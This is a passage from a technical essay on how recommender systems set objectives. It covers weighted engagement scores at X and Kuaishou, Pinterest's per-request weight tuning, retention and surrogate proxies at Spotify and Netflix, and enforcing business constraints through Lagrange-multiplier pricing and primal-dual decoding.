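The click-trained version still had 0.126% more daily users than the production system, and adding the new rewards raised the gain to 0.153%. Clicks on notifications rose as well. At JD.com, clicks and transactions also rose together. This can happen because a system that is off the Pareto front can improve on everything at once. Even then, the operator needs weights to decide which improvements to favour, and the trade-offs get harder as the system nears the front.

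### How operators set the weights

The usual method is a weighted sum of predicted actions, with weights that people set by hand. The social network X publishes its formula, in which a transformer predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post and the final score is a weighted combination of those predictions.

Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, gives approximate weights from the code as of August: 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, describes a release from after 24 November in which a like had a weight of 0.708. The table applies four of the weights Mick lists to a post with invented probabilities.

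| Predicted action | Weight | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 10% | +0.071 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.5% | +0.100 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | 0.1% | −0.056 |
| Report | −234 | 0.1% | −0.234 |

The total is −0.119, but it would be +0.115 without the one-in-a-thousand chance of a report. Plain cross-entropy on a log of these events would tend to favour the post, because most of the targets would be likes and the few reports would also count in its favour.

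The weights are policy choices, and X revises them often. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in four steps. In 2023, when the service was still called Twitter, a reply counted as much as 54 likes, based on the figures in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. By August 2026, a reply counted as much as ten likes. A next-item model trained on X's August log would inherit that month's weights because they influenced what people saw, and engineers would have no setting to change them afterwards.

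Kuaishou's engineers consider hand-tuned sums inaccurate and insufficiently personal. OneRec replaces them with the P-Score (preference score), the output of a neural network. The network has a separate branch for each objective, such as clicks, long views and likes, and a final layer combines the branches with information about the user and the video into a single number $p$. With $y_k = 1$ if the user gave response $k$ and 0 otherwise, the loss for that number is

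$$L_P = -\sum_k w_k\big[\,y_k\ln p + (1-y_k)\ln(1-p)\,\big].$$

A single number has to predict all the responses at once, so it must compromise. If $r_k(x,a)$ is the probability of response $k$, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

$$p^*(x,a) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,a)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

This is a weighted average of the predicted actions, with the same weights for everyone. Given unlimited data, the published loss therefore produces the kind of sum that the P-Score was meant to replace. The score differs between users because the probabilities differ, which is also true of X's score. Any advantage must come from how the network learns from limited data, or from details that the formula leaves out. Engineers still set the weights $w_k$, adjusting them until the score ranks videos better on every objective.

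Using the P-Score as the reward raised watch time by 0.21% in Kuaishou's main app and 0.71% in the Lite version, compared with OneRec without it. The number of videos viewed also rose, by 0.17% and 0.35% respectively, so the fall in views under the single reward was avoidable. But the test doesn't compare the P-Score with a hand-tuned sum, so it is evidence for rewarding several objectives rather than for learning how to combine them.

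### Changing the trade-off at serving time

Pinterest also ranks by a weighted sum. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He et al., 2026) reports that changes to the weights often took weeks or months to test and launch. Engineers kept retraining the ranking model in the meantime, so the weights could become out of date. The paper's system, PRL-PUTS, picks new weights for each request without changing the ranking model.

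It controls two of the weights, one on saves and one on impressions of Pins in a related-Pin context. Each can take seven values, which makes 49 combinations. Pinterest first applied random combinations to up to 1.25% of requests. From the results, a model learned to predict two probabilities for any request and combination $c$: that the user saves at least one Pin, $Q_{\text{save}}$, and that at least one related-Pin impression follows, $Q_{\text{related}}$. For each request, the system then uses the combination that maximises

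$$\alpha\,Q_{\text{related}}(x,c) + (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{save}}(x,c).$$

Staff can change $\alpha$ in a configuration file without retraining anything. Zhou and colleagues tried 25 values on held-out data, discarded the dominated values, and tested three of the rest for two weeks, each on 1% of traffic. A successful session is one with at least one key positive action.

| Measure | α = 0.17 | α = 0.21 | α = 0.24 |
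|---|---|---|---|
| Saves | +2.26% | +1.35% | +0.66% |
| Related-Pin impressions | −0.21% | −0.04% | +0.30% |
| Successful sessions | −0.09% | −0.02% | +0.13% |

The setting with the largest gain in saves had the worst result for successful sessions. A small change in the weight $\alpha$ reversed the sign on two of the three measures.

Varying the weights between requests also seems to help in itself. PRL-PUTS raised the average weight on related-Pin impressions from 9.1 to 11.83. When the team applied PRL-PUTS's average weights to every request, saves fell by 0.24%, while PRL-PUTS itself raised them by 0.12% in the same comparison. This is better evidence for personal weights than Kuaishou's, because it compares them with fixed weights that have the same average.

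The offline forecasts ranked the three settings correctly on both objectives but predicted the size of each effect less reliably. With $\alpha$ at 0.21, the team expected 0.41% more related-Pin impressions and got 0.04% fewer. In a later test with a separate $\alpha$ for each group of users, the team forecast that the balanced setting would raise saves by 3.12% in the least active group, but saves fell by 1.42%. An operator could use such a front to decide what to test, but the forecast results aren't guaranteed.

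PRL-PUTS handles only two objectives, both measured immediately. Zhou and colleagues note that a single setting is not enough for three or more objectives. Some generative recommenders allow similar control by taking the desired outcome as an input, but the operator must still choose that outcome.

### Where a weighted sum fails

Maximizing a weighted sum cannot produce every policy an operator might reasonably want. If we add an item D to the example, with 0.28 clicks and 1.6 minutes per showing, no single item dominates it, since it gets more clicks than B and more minutes than C. Yet D beats C on the weighted sum only if $w$ is above 0.3 and beats B only if $w$ is below 0.1. No weight satisfies both conditions, so D never has the highest weighted sum.

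On a plot of clicks against minutes, D lies inside the straight line from B to C. The front through the three single items therefore bends inwards at D, making it non-convex. A weighted sum can only find points where the front is straight or bulges outwards. These are called supported points, and Zhou and colleagues use "supported" to describe the trade-offs that varying $\alpha$ produces.

Whether this matters depends on what the operator wants to balance. Showing B 60% of the time and C 40% gives 0.28 clicks and 1.92 minutes on average, which beats D. If only averages count and the service can randomise, the operator loses nothing by ignoring D. But an operator who wants every showing to offer a fair chance of a click and a fair amount of viewing will prefer D, because each showing in the mixture offers only one or the other. A rule that minimises the largest percentage shortfall from the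 best available figure would choose D, which falls 30% short on clicks and 33% short on minutes, whereas B falls 50% short on clicks and C 50% short on minutes.

The mixture of B and C is also hard to reach with a weighted sum. As $w$ passes 1/6, the best choice jumps from always C to always B, and no value of $w$ makes a mixture score higher than both. The problem is milder across a whole service, because different contexts switch at different weights, so the totals change more gradually.

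A constant weight also assumes that the tenth minute is worth as much as the first. Pinterest instead counts a request with ten saves the same as a request with one. It says it does this to make the estimates more stable, but this also gives no value to any save after the first.

### Separate predictions for each action

One possible fix is to predict each action separately, as X and Pinterest do with a network that has one output, or head, per action. If the heads are trained on all exposures, they avoid the old recommender's bias in the same way as a conditional click forecast. A rare action also doesn't compete with a common one for the same probability.

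This fixes the frequency weighting completely. In the example, the heads would learn every item's click chance and viewing time, which is everything the operator needs to know about users, but these predictions alone don't determine whether to show B or C.

No amount of training can determine how much each action is worth. The combined loss of the heads is $\sum_k \lambda_k L_k$, where $L_k$ is the loss of head $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is a positive weight. If the heads are flexible enough, each loss is minimized when its head predicts the true value for its own action, whatever the $\lambda_k$ are. Two operators with identical logs, one with $w = 0.1$ and the other with $w = 0.5$, would therefore train identical models, even though they should show different items. When heads share most of a network of limited size, the $\lambda_k$ do affect which predictions are most accurate, but how accurately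 a model predicts an action does not determine how much the action is worth.

According to Mick, X's code predicts whether the user will finish a video but gives that prediction a weight of zero, so it has no effect on the ranking. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Musk said X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading. However accurate those models become, someone will have to decide how many likes a completed article is worth.

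Data can help the operator choose the weights if the operator values engagement mainly as a sign that people will come back. The operator could then estimate how much each action adds to retention and derive the weights from those estimates. This requires retention data, which arrive days or weeks after the recommendation, long after the next item has been logged.

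## Retention and other delayed outcomes

In the invented example, item B brings the most viewing time and item C gives the best chance that the user returns the next day. The next logged interaction records neither outcome, and a model trained on it ranks item A first, although A does worst on both. An operator who wants users to return needs a target that includes what they do in the days after the recommendation.

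### The retention objective

Let $R_k$ equal 1 if the user is active $k$ days after the recommendation and 0 otherwise. If policy $\pi$ makes all later recommendations, the retention value of showing item $a$ in context $x$ is

$$Q^\pi(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}R_k \;\Big|\; x, a, \pi\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes a return tomorrow count for more than a return next month. The next-item loss is $-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the next logged item. This loss doesn't include $R_k$, so it gives the same credit to an item that brings someone back for a month as to one they click and then forget.

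Services define the sum differently. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) gives each Pinterest recommendation a reward of 1 if the user returns within a set window, and discounts later rewards. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) minimises the discounted sum of the gaps between a user's visits to Kuaishou.

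A small difference in next-day return can add up over time when each return makes further returns more likely. Suppose people who use the app one day have a 50% chance of using it the next, while people who skip a day have a 10% chance. With $\gamma = 0.95$, one extra return is then worth $1/(1 - 0.95 \times 0.4) = 1.61$ discounted return days. C's lead over B of three percentage points is therefore worth about 48 discounted return days per thousand showings.

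### Sparse, late and hard to credit

A user may watch a hundred videos in a day, but that day provides only one observation of whether they returned the next day. That observation is also noisy. Cai and colleagues note that return depends on events outside the app and on the day of the week, and that very active users return often anyway.

In the example, a standard experiment with 5% significance and 80% power needs about 80 showings each of B and C to detect the difference in their click rates, but about 4,350 of each to detect the difference in next-day return. If the difference in return were a tenth as large, which is more realistic for one video among a hundred, the experiment would need more than 400,000 of each.

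The signal also arrives late. Kuaishou waits hours or days to see whether a user returns. Spotify judges podcast recommendations by how much users listen over 60 days, so the full result for a new show comes too late to guide recommendations while the show is new.

Even when the outcome is known, it is hard to say which recommendation caused it. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a listener who finds a podcast through search, sees it again in later recommendations, and still listens two months later. The first recommendation, the later reminders and an earlier playlist could all have contributed. The paper compares the problem to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health.

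Reinforcement learning assigns credit through $Q^\pi$. A recommendation gets credit for the change it makes to expected future returns, and none for returns that would have happened anyway. Estimating $Q^\pi$ for all app use takes enormous amounts of data, so Spotify narrowed the question. Its engineers assumed that recommendations help in the long run mainly by starting habits with particular shows. For a show the user has never tried, the score is then

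$$\text{score} = P(\text{listen} \mid \text{shown}) \times (1 + \text{expected later days of listening to that show}).$$

Suppose 10% of users would try podcast P and return to it on two later days, while 6% would try podcast Q and return on eight. Counting the first day, P scores 0.30 expected listening days and Q scores 0.54, although P is more likely to get the immediate listen. The full formula subtracts the listening that would have happened without the recommendation. Spotify could ignore this term for new shows, because users who didn't see the promotion were about ten times less likely to discover the show. In offline experiments, the formula's structure reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with generic methods.

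Spotify tested the long-term score against a model trained by binary cross-entropy to predict whether a user would listen straight away. Each user in twelve countries received one podcast recommendation on the home screen. For 63% of users, the tested policies did not all pick the same show. Among these users, the long-term score led to fewer first listens, but over 60 days it led to 81% more minutes spent on the recommended show and 32% more days of listening to it.

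This is good evidence that delay is a separate problem from the confusion between exposure and preference that affects a next-item model. The control avoided that confusion because it predicted how people would respond to being shown a podcast, but it still chose shows that people tried and dropped. In a second, nine-week test on a whole row of recommendations, total podcast listening in week eight rose by 1.7%. Neither result measures how often people opened Spotify, and the score ignores some effects on whether people come back, such as a recommendation so annoying that the user closes the app.

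### Heavy users and users who leave

Adding up the loss over interactions creates a separate bias because it weights each user, like each kind of event, by their share of the log. Suppose 20 of a service's 100 users each log 100 interactions a week and the other 80 each log five. The 20 heavy users supply 2,000 of the 2,400 terms, or 83%, but would have only 20% of the weight in an average over users. A small fraction of users often accounts for most engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a workshop with staff of seven large platforms.

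Light users have more room than heavy users to increase their visits, and they may want different things. Kuaishou trains separate retention policies for very active and less active users so that the very active ones don't dominate what the system learns.

Users who stay can each add hundreds of terms to the loss, so they get more weight than users who leave early. Engineers can correct this by averaging the loss within each user's history before averaging across users. Even then, someone who quits after a run of bad recommendations has no next item, so the last recommendation adds no term to the loss. The training data therefore contain little information about users leaving, which is the outcome the operator most wants to avoid.

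A model could treat a user's leaving as a possible next event. Cross-entropy would then reward it for predicting departures accurately, whether or not its recommendations could have prevented them.

### Predicting further ahead

One possible solution is to predict several future items instead of one. *Not Only NTP* (Li, Kou and colleagues, 2026) does this at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services company, with a method called NONTP (NTP stands for next-token prediction). In the paper's example, a customer orders food three times, books a beauty salon twice, makes a group purchase and then books a hotel. At the second salon booking, ordinary training has the model predict only the group purchase, so the model gets no direct signal to learn about the shift towards hotels and other services.

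NONTP adds a loss that trains the model's internal state at each step to match its states one, two and three steps later, and to differ from those of other users. A second loss helps with business lines that have little data. The first loss alone raised the hit rate at 10 on Meituan's data from 0.0361 to 0.0445, and the two together raised it to 0.0485. On shorter Amazon histories, the full method gained only 2.8%. In a 14-day online test, click-through rose by 1.8% and the value of goods sold by 2.1%.

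These are useful gains, but the target is still a prediction of what users will do. In its simplest form, a loss over $K$ future items is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_\theta(y_{n+k}\mid x_n).$$

The minimiser of NONTP's future-step loss is the distribution of later items under the old recommender. A model that learns this distribution perfectly may predict that one recommendation usually leads to a long visit and another to a short one, but the loss does not reward it for choosing the one that leads to the long visit. The loss also leaves out any position with no item $k$ steps later, so it never penalises the end of a history. Li and colleagues don't report retention, so we cannot tell from their test whether predicting further ahead brought people back.

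### Proxies and the surrogate condition

Many services avoid the wait by using a proxy, a signal they can observe quickly, in place of the late outcome. Netflix uses reward models for this purpose, and their output sets the weights on its training examples.

Medical statisticians worked out when such a substitution is valid. Let $Y$ be the late outcome, such as days active over the next two months, and let $S$ be the early signals. The surrogate condition requires that

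$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, x, a] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, x].$$

Once we know the early signals and the context, learning which item the service showed must not change the forecast. In other words, the proxy must carry the item's whole effect on the outcome. If it does, an engineer can estimate $h(S,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S,x]$ from past users and average it over the early signals that follow a new recommendation:

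$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x,a] = \mathbb{E}\big[h(S,x)\mid x,a\big].$$

The function $h$ is called a surrogate index. *PROXIMA* (2026) traces the condition to work by Prentice in 1989 and the index to a 2019 paper on causal inference. The relationship between $S$ and $Y$ must also be the same for the new users as for the old ones.

A proxy that correlates with the outcome can still favor the wrong item. In the running example, an operator who used average minutes as a proxy for return would show B and get three fewer returns per hundred showings than with C.

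Spotify tested a more plausible proxy, next-day return, which is whether a listener comes back to a podcast the day after discovering it. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald et al., 2025) used real listening records to simulate recommendations of 200 shows, with total active days over 60 days as the goal. It measured regret, the gap between a policy's results and those of always choosing the best show. Only the system that learned from next-day return alone had regret that showed no sign of levelling off. Shows with the same next-day return can differ greatly in active days over two months. A weekly podcast, for instance, may have no new episode the next day.

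Measuring the outcome itself over a short period can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook removed several quality adjustments, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active on most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

Such proxies often work well, though. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts from 14 days of data with effects measured on day 63 in 200 Netflix experiments, and the statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. Agreement can include cases where neither measure found an effect, so the results for successful changes are more informative. The forecasts identified 65% of the changes that had a significant benefit on day 63, and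 79% of the changes they identified had such a benefit.

*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, lists situations where short-term versions of the outcome may work poorly. Monthly activity has no obvious equivalent in a two-week test, and travel bookings are too rare for such a short test. New products and radical redesigns are also difficult because the old relationship between early and late behaviour may no longer hold.

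Some proxies also make it easier to assign credit to individual items. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) uses visits to content that a user has already saved. If someone saves a ramen recipe on Pinterest and opens it again days later, the return can be credited to that recipe. After saving a Pin, 19.5% of users saw it again the next day, and 8.7% did on day nine. This proxy captures only part of retention, because people also return for things they never saved.

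### How Pinterest looked for early signals

Wang and colleagues searched systematically for early behaviour that predicts a lasting increase in use. They studied what users did on a single "pivot day" after being active on at most one day in each of the two previous weeks. A user counted as a success if they were active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks, and about 4% were.

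The researchers started with 174 measures of behaviour on the pivot day, such as saves, clicks and searches, and combined them into about a thousand candidate signals. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict who would become active. Its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.70, which means it scored a user who became active above one who didn't 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model is too weak to predict one person's behaviour reliably, but Pinterest needed it only to choose signals for testing.

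Wang and colleagues first compared each measure with the user's own past levels. When they then divided it by the number of Pins seen and subtracted the user's typical rate, several results changed sign. Suppose a user normally sees 100 Pins and clicks five, but on the pivot day sees 400 and clicks twelve. Clicks have more than doubled, but the rate per Pin has fallen from 5% to 3%.

| Behaviour on the pivot day | Link with later activity, by level | Link after controlling for exposure |
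|---|---|---|
| Light engagement across many topics | positive | negative |
| Clicks on Pins | positive | negative |
| Use of many parts of the app | positive | negative |
| Deep engagement across many topics | positive | positive |
| Exploring from one Pin to related Pins | positive | positive |
| Saves | positive | positive |

Next-item logs are filled with events like clicks. At Pinterest, a higher click count mostly reflected more browsing, and users with more clicks per Pin seen were less likely to become regular users. The workshop participants reported a similar pattern at other companies, where longer, more effortful and more deliberate actions tended to matter more for retention.

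Further analysis linked deep actions to longer visits, and longer visits to earlier returns. After saving and opening a Pin on the home feed, users viewed an average of 7.80 more pages of recommendations, compared with 4.45 from the home feed alone. Users whose visits lasted more than five minutes came back about 2.2 hours sooner than those with shorter visits.

These are correlations. Someone renovating a kitchen may save many Pins and return for weeks whatever Pinterest shows them. Pinterest therefore turned the signals into rewards and tested them in experiments:

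- The deeper-session reward adds up later saves, downloads and screenshots in the same visit, and discounts those further from the recommendation.
- The negative reward penalises Pins that people open and leave almost immediately without doing anything further.
- The new-use reward doubles the training weight of Pins that users engage with outside their established interests.

The home-feed tests ran for three to four weeks on 1.5% of traffic. Core users are Pinterest's more active users.

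| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, others | Time spent, core users | Time spent, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Negative | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New uses | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

The deeper-session reward increased successful sessions twice as much for less active users. It also raised weekly active users by 0.1%, and a similar reward for notifications raised them by 0.11%. These gains in weekly active users are the most direct evidence on retention, because successful sessions and time spent are proxies for it. Pinterest did find, however, that successful sessions correlate with weekly use.

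The first version of the negative reward failed for less active users. It penalised any opening of a Pin that lasted under a second and led to no further action. Overall home-feed results improved, but a longer measurement showed that retention and engagement fell among these users. For them, the chance of a useful later action rose sharply at about half a second, so the one-second limit had penalised useful openings. Pinterest then set separate limits for less active and more active users, and the trends in daily, weekly and monthly use were positive for both groups. *PROXIMA* addresses this kind of failure by checking an existing proxy in each user segment.

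### Learning from returns themselves

Kuaishou tried to optimise more directly for users returning to the app. Its 2023 system, RLUR (reinforcement learning for user retention), kept the existing models that predict watch time, likes and other responses. For each request, it set eight weights for combining their predictions and showed the six videos with the highest combined scores.

The main reward, given only at the end of a visit, was the time until the next one. Cai and colleagues applied no discount within a visit, because even a mild one would have made return almost irrelevant to early requests. With a discount factor of 0.95 per request, a return after 50 requests would count for only 8% of its value. They also divided each gap between visits by its predicted length, which reduces the noise from differences between users. To speed up learning, they added a reward based on users' immediate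 responses.

In a simulator, a basic version of RLUR that considered only the next return averaged 2.001 days between visits. Including later returns reduced the average to 1.961 days, and the full system reduced it to 1.892. Kuaishou then compared RLUR in its live app with an older method of searching for good weights. After 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often, daily users were up 0.2%, and next-day retention was up 0.053%. The gains grew slowly until day 80 and then rose sharply, so a two-week test would have missed most of the effect. The live comparison changed both the goal and the learning method, so the gains can't all be attributed to the retention goal.

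Spotify's Impatient Bandits system deals with delay by forecasting a show's total listening over 60 days and updating that forecast daily. It uses a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options and learns only about the ones it tries. The system learns from past shows how each day of listening relates to the 60-day total. For a new show, it starts with a broad estimate, narrows it as listeners return or stay away, and tracks the remaining uncertainty. No early signal has to satisfy the surrogate condition, because later days can still correct the forecast. On Spotify's data, forecasts were already fairly accurate after ten days.

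The live test compared the method with Spotify's earlier long-term system, which could not learn whether people kept returning to a show until 60 days after they discovered it. For recently released shows, discoveries per recommendation rose by nearly 30%, and return days over the next two months rose by more than 50%. Across all shows on the tested row, return days rose by more than 10%, while discoveries fell slightly. The live version used the daily forecasts without deliberately exploring, so the test supports learning from partial outcomes but not the full bandit algorithm.

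### When accurate predictions reduce satisfaction

These systems assume that engineers can observe the important outcomes within weeks or months, but tastes may take years to form. Samsun Knight, an economist at the University of Toronto, published a model of this problem in 2026. In the model, which Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, people enjoy a style more as they get used to it, up to a point, and then tire of it.

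Always playing the genre a listener will enjoy most right now can lower their total enjoyment. Suppose their enjoyment of a familiar genre starts at 0.60 and falls by 0.05 with each play, while their enjoyment of an unfamiliar genre starts at 0.30 and rises by 0.10 with each play, up to 0.70. A service that follows this rule, and picks the familiar genre in a tie, plays the familiar genre seven times before trying the other. Total enjoyment over eight plays is 3.45, whereas five plays of the unfamiliar genre and three of the familiar one would give 4.15.

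Knight studies two kinds of recommender. The first treats engagement as a fixed measure of quality and doesn't account for how its own choices have changed the listener's familiarity with the material. It can reach a self-confirming equilibrium, in which its predictions are accurate for the recommendations it keeps making and it never learns what effect others would have. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this recommender's rate of exploration eventually falls to zero. The second recommender models how tastes change but plans over too short a period, so it also stops recommending unfamiliar material too early.

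A next-item model trained on long histories could learn that the tenth play of a song makes an eleventh less likely. But even if it predicted boredom correctly, its training would not reward it for holding back a favourite song for a while, or for recommending several songs the listener finds dull at first in order to build a new taste.

Knight also ran 1,000 simulations, in which moderate prediction errors raised long-run satisfaction because they sometimes introduced unfamiliar content and gave users a break from their favourites. Large errors lowered satisfaction. The result depends on the assumed pattern of enjoyment. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, stresses that the model uses no subscriber data and doesn't estimate cancellations. The model proves that accurate prediction and falling satisfaction can occur together, but not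 that they do on Spotify or Netflix. A service could also get the benefit by introducing variety deliberately, without making its predictions worse.

### Does better prediction already bring people back?

An engineer could reply that people return to services that show them things they like, so a better next-item model should improve retention without any special target. Substantial evidence supports this. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that in experiments, feeds ranked by predicted engagement typically have 1% to 9% more daily users in the long run than chronological feeds. Many ranking changes also move engagement and retention in the same direction.

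Recent generative recommenders fit this pattern. In tests by Liang and colleagues, Kuaishou's click-trained notification model raised click-through by 0.998% and brought in more daily users. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a version of OneRec at Kwai Brazil with extra components for watch time, sharing and new content. In a seven-day test, this version raised time per device by 0.37% and the number of users retained on day seven by 0.19% compared with the ordinary version.

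These results show that predicting engagement is much better than ignoring it. They cannot show that predicted engagement is the best target for retention, because a chronological feed is a weak baseline and the ranked feeds in those experiments also included quality adjustments and many other terms.

Changing a recommender's target can reduce immediate responses but increase later use, as Spotify's tests and two changes at YouTube show. In 2012, YouTube began to maximise watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues describe a later change in which YouTube demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

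Kuaishou's notification tests come closest to showing whether predictive accuracy conflicts with growth in daily users. When Liang and colleagues added rewards for what people did after clicking, the model's offline accuracy fell while the gain in daily users increased. The drop in accuracy was tiny, so this is only weak evidence of a conflict. A stronger test would change only next-item accuracy and follow users with and without the change for several months.

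## Business constraints

Business rules can limit what a service recommends, even if it can perfectly predict how each item affects clicks, viewing time and retention. A film may have no licence in the viewer's country, or a contract may promise new creators a share of exposures. The operator then wants the best policy that follows these rules, but next-item cross-entropy doesn't include them.

### Constraints and preferences

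A preference changes how much a recommendation is worth, while a constraint limits which recommendations the service may make. Let $G(\pi)$ be the share of showings that go to new creators. An operator who merely likes new creators maximises $J(\pi) + wG(\pi)$, a weighted sum of objectives. An operator with a quota $R$ solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\pi) \ge R.$$

In the invented example, item B averages 2.4 minutes of viewing per showing and item C, the new creator's clip, averages 1.2. If the operator wants to maximize viewing time but gives C a bonus worth one minute, B still ranks higher, by 2.4 to 2.2, and C is never shown. However large the bonus, an item with a high enough average would still outrank C. A 20% quota guarantees that C is shown, but average viewing time falls from 2.4 to 2.16 minutes.

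Companies use both preferences and hard constraints. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a ByteDance shopping recommender that arranges products, videos, livestreams and advertisements on one page. The system applies a preference for advertisements by adding a constant to each one's score. Larger constants brought advertisers more value, but every constant ByteDance tried also lowered the rate at which users bought something. The system also applies a hard constraint against duplicates by giving any item already on the page a score of minus infinity, so it cannot appear twice, however high its predicted appeal.

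Constraints differ in how much the service must know to check them:

| Scope | Example | Needed for the check |
|---|---|---|
| One item | No film without a licence in the viewer's country | The item and the user's context |
| One slate | At least two new titles on each page | The other items on the page |
| All traffic | At most a tenth of exposures for content farms | A running count across requests |

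Some business rules, such as age limits, apply to single items. *LEGIT* (Fang, Liu and Saliba, 2026) describes another such rule at Uber Eats, that a store must deliver to the user's location, and a rule for the whole page, that each menu item must belong to the store above it. Netflix has similar page rules. According to *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a comedy row may hold only comedies, and Netflix sometimes pins a row, such as popular games, to a fixed position.

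Caps, creator quotas and advertising budgets apply to all traffic combined. A 10% cap can be broken by ten million pages together even though no single page can break it. An advertiser's daily budget also connects requests, because each time an ad is shown, less money is left for later requests.

### Why likelihood cannot express a rule

Cross-entropy treats every logged interaction as a correct answer, even when the item breaks a business rule. A perfectly trained next-item model therefore gives rule-breaking items a total probability equal to their share of the logged interactions. For example, if 5% of the items the old recommender showed broke a rule, and people clicked those items twice as often as others, they would account for 9.5% of the clicks and of the model's probability.

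A rule introduced today has no examples in the log. Suppose the operator bans item A, the reposted viral clip, after a copyright complaint. A model trained on yesterday's log still gives A a probability of 0.5. A model that gave A zero probability, as the ban requires, would have infinite loss on that log because half the targets are A. Retraining lowers A's probability only slowly. If the training data cover ten weeks and the ban has been in force for one of them, A still gets about 0.45.

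Cross-entropy training teaches a business rule best when the rule is old and the previous recommender never broke it, because the training data then contains no violations. The loss is then lowest when forbidden items get zero probability, so a well-trained model will mostly comply. But a softmax over finite scores gives every item some probability, and a million forbidden items with a probability of one in a hundred million each add up to 1%. GenPage first learns from pages that Netflix's production system built, but Wang and colleagues still write that training signals "cannot guarantee strict compliance".

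Falling behind a quota for new items also has no effect on training, because the loss adds one term per logged interaction and that term doesn't depend on how many new items the service has already shown. With a quota of 20% for C, an app that samples from the model in the example shows C 14.3% of the time, and an app that always picks the top item never shows it.

### From a fixed penalty to a price

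An engineer could add a fixed bonus to the scores of items that help meet a rule, or subtract a fixed penalty from the scores of items that break it. ByteDance's system penalises violations of its milder rules by subtracting 0.1 from a candidate's score before the softmax. That lowers the candidate's odds against an unpenalised one by only about 10%, so a popular item will often be chosen anyway.

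Raising the weight doesn't reliably meet a quota, because the weight needed depends on the items available. Suppose the best new clip scores between 0 and 2.4 minutes below the best clip overall, with every gap in that range equally likely across requests. A bonus of 0.48 minutes then gives new clips 20% of showings. If next month's new clips are weaker and the gaps range from 0 to 4.8 minutes, the same bonus gives them 10%.

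A Lagrange multiplier replaces the fixed weight with a price, $\lambda \ge 0$, that depends on whether the policy meets the rule:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(G(\pi) - R\big).$$

The method looks for the policy that maximises this expression and the $\lambda$ that minimises it. When $G$ is below $R$, the bracket is negative, so raising $\lambda$ lowers the expression. When $G$ is above $R$, $\lambda$ falls, and it reaches zero if meeting the quota does not reduce $J$. At the solution, $\lambda$ is the rate at which $J$ would improve if the operator relaxed the quota, which economists call the shadow price. In the example it is 1.2 minutes, the viewing time lost each time C replaces B.

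A simple way to find the price is to adjust it after every showing:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(R - c)\big),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the app showed C and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting price of zero, each showing of B adds 0.02. After 60 showings the price reaches 1.2 and C wins the tie. Showing C takes off 0.08, which four showings of B restore, so from then on C gets one showing in five. The slow start leaves C about 12 showings short, but that shortfall never grows. A fixed weight could not have produced this mixture, since it would have shown B every time or C every time. The operator also has to choose only the quota, which is usually easier to justify to a colleague than a weight.

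### Spotify's primal-dual decoding

Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, use such a price while building a single slate. The trained model stays as it is, and only the rule for choosing items from its output changes. Let $b(i)$ be the amount item $i$ contributes to some requirement, such as 1 for a new item and 0 for any other. A slate with $K$ slots should solve

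$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(a_k \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} b(a_k) \ge R,$$

without using any item twice. The decoder cannot work this out in advance, because the model's probabilities for later slots depend on what fills the earlier ones. It instead fills one slot at a time with the item that has the highest score,

$$p_\theta(i \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}) + \lambda_{k-1}\,b(i),$$

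and then updates the price, starting from $\lambda_0 = 1$:

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{k-1}\exp\!\big[-\eta\,\big(b(a_k) - R/K\big)\big].$$

$R/K$ is the contribution each slot must make on average. An item that contributes more than this lowers the required average for the next slot, and an item that contributes less raises it.

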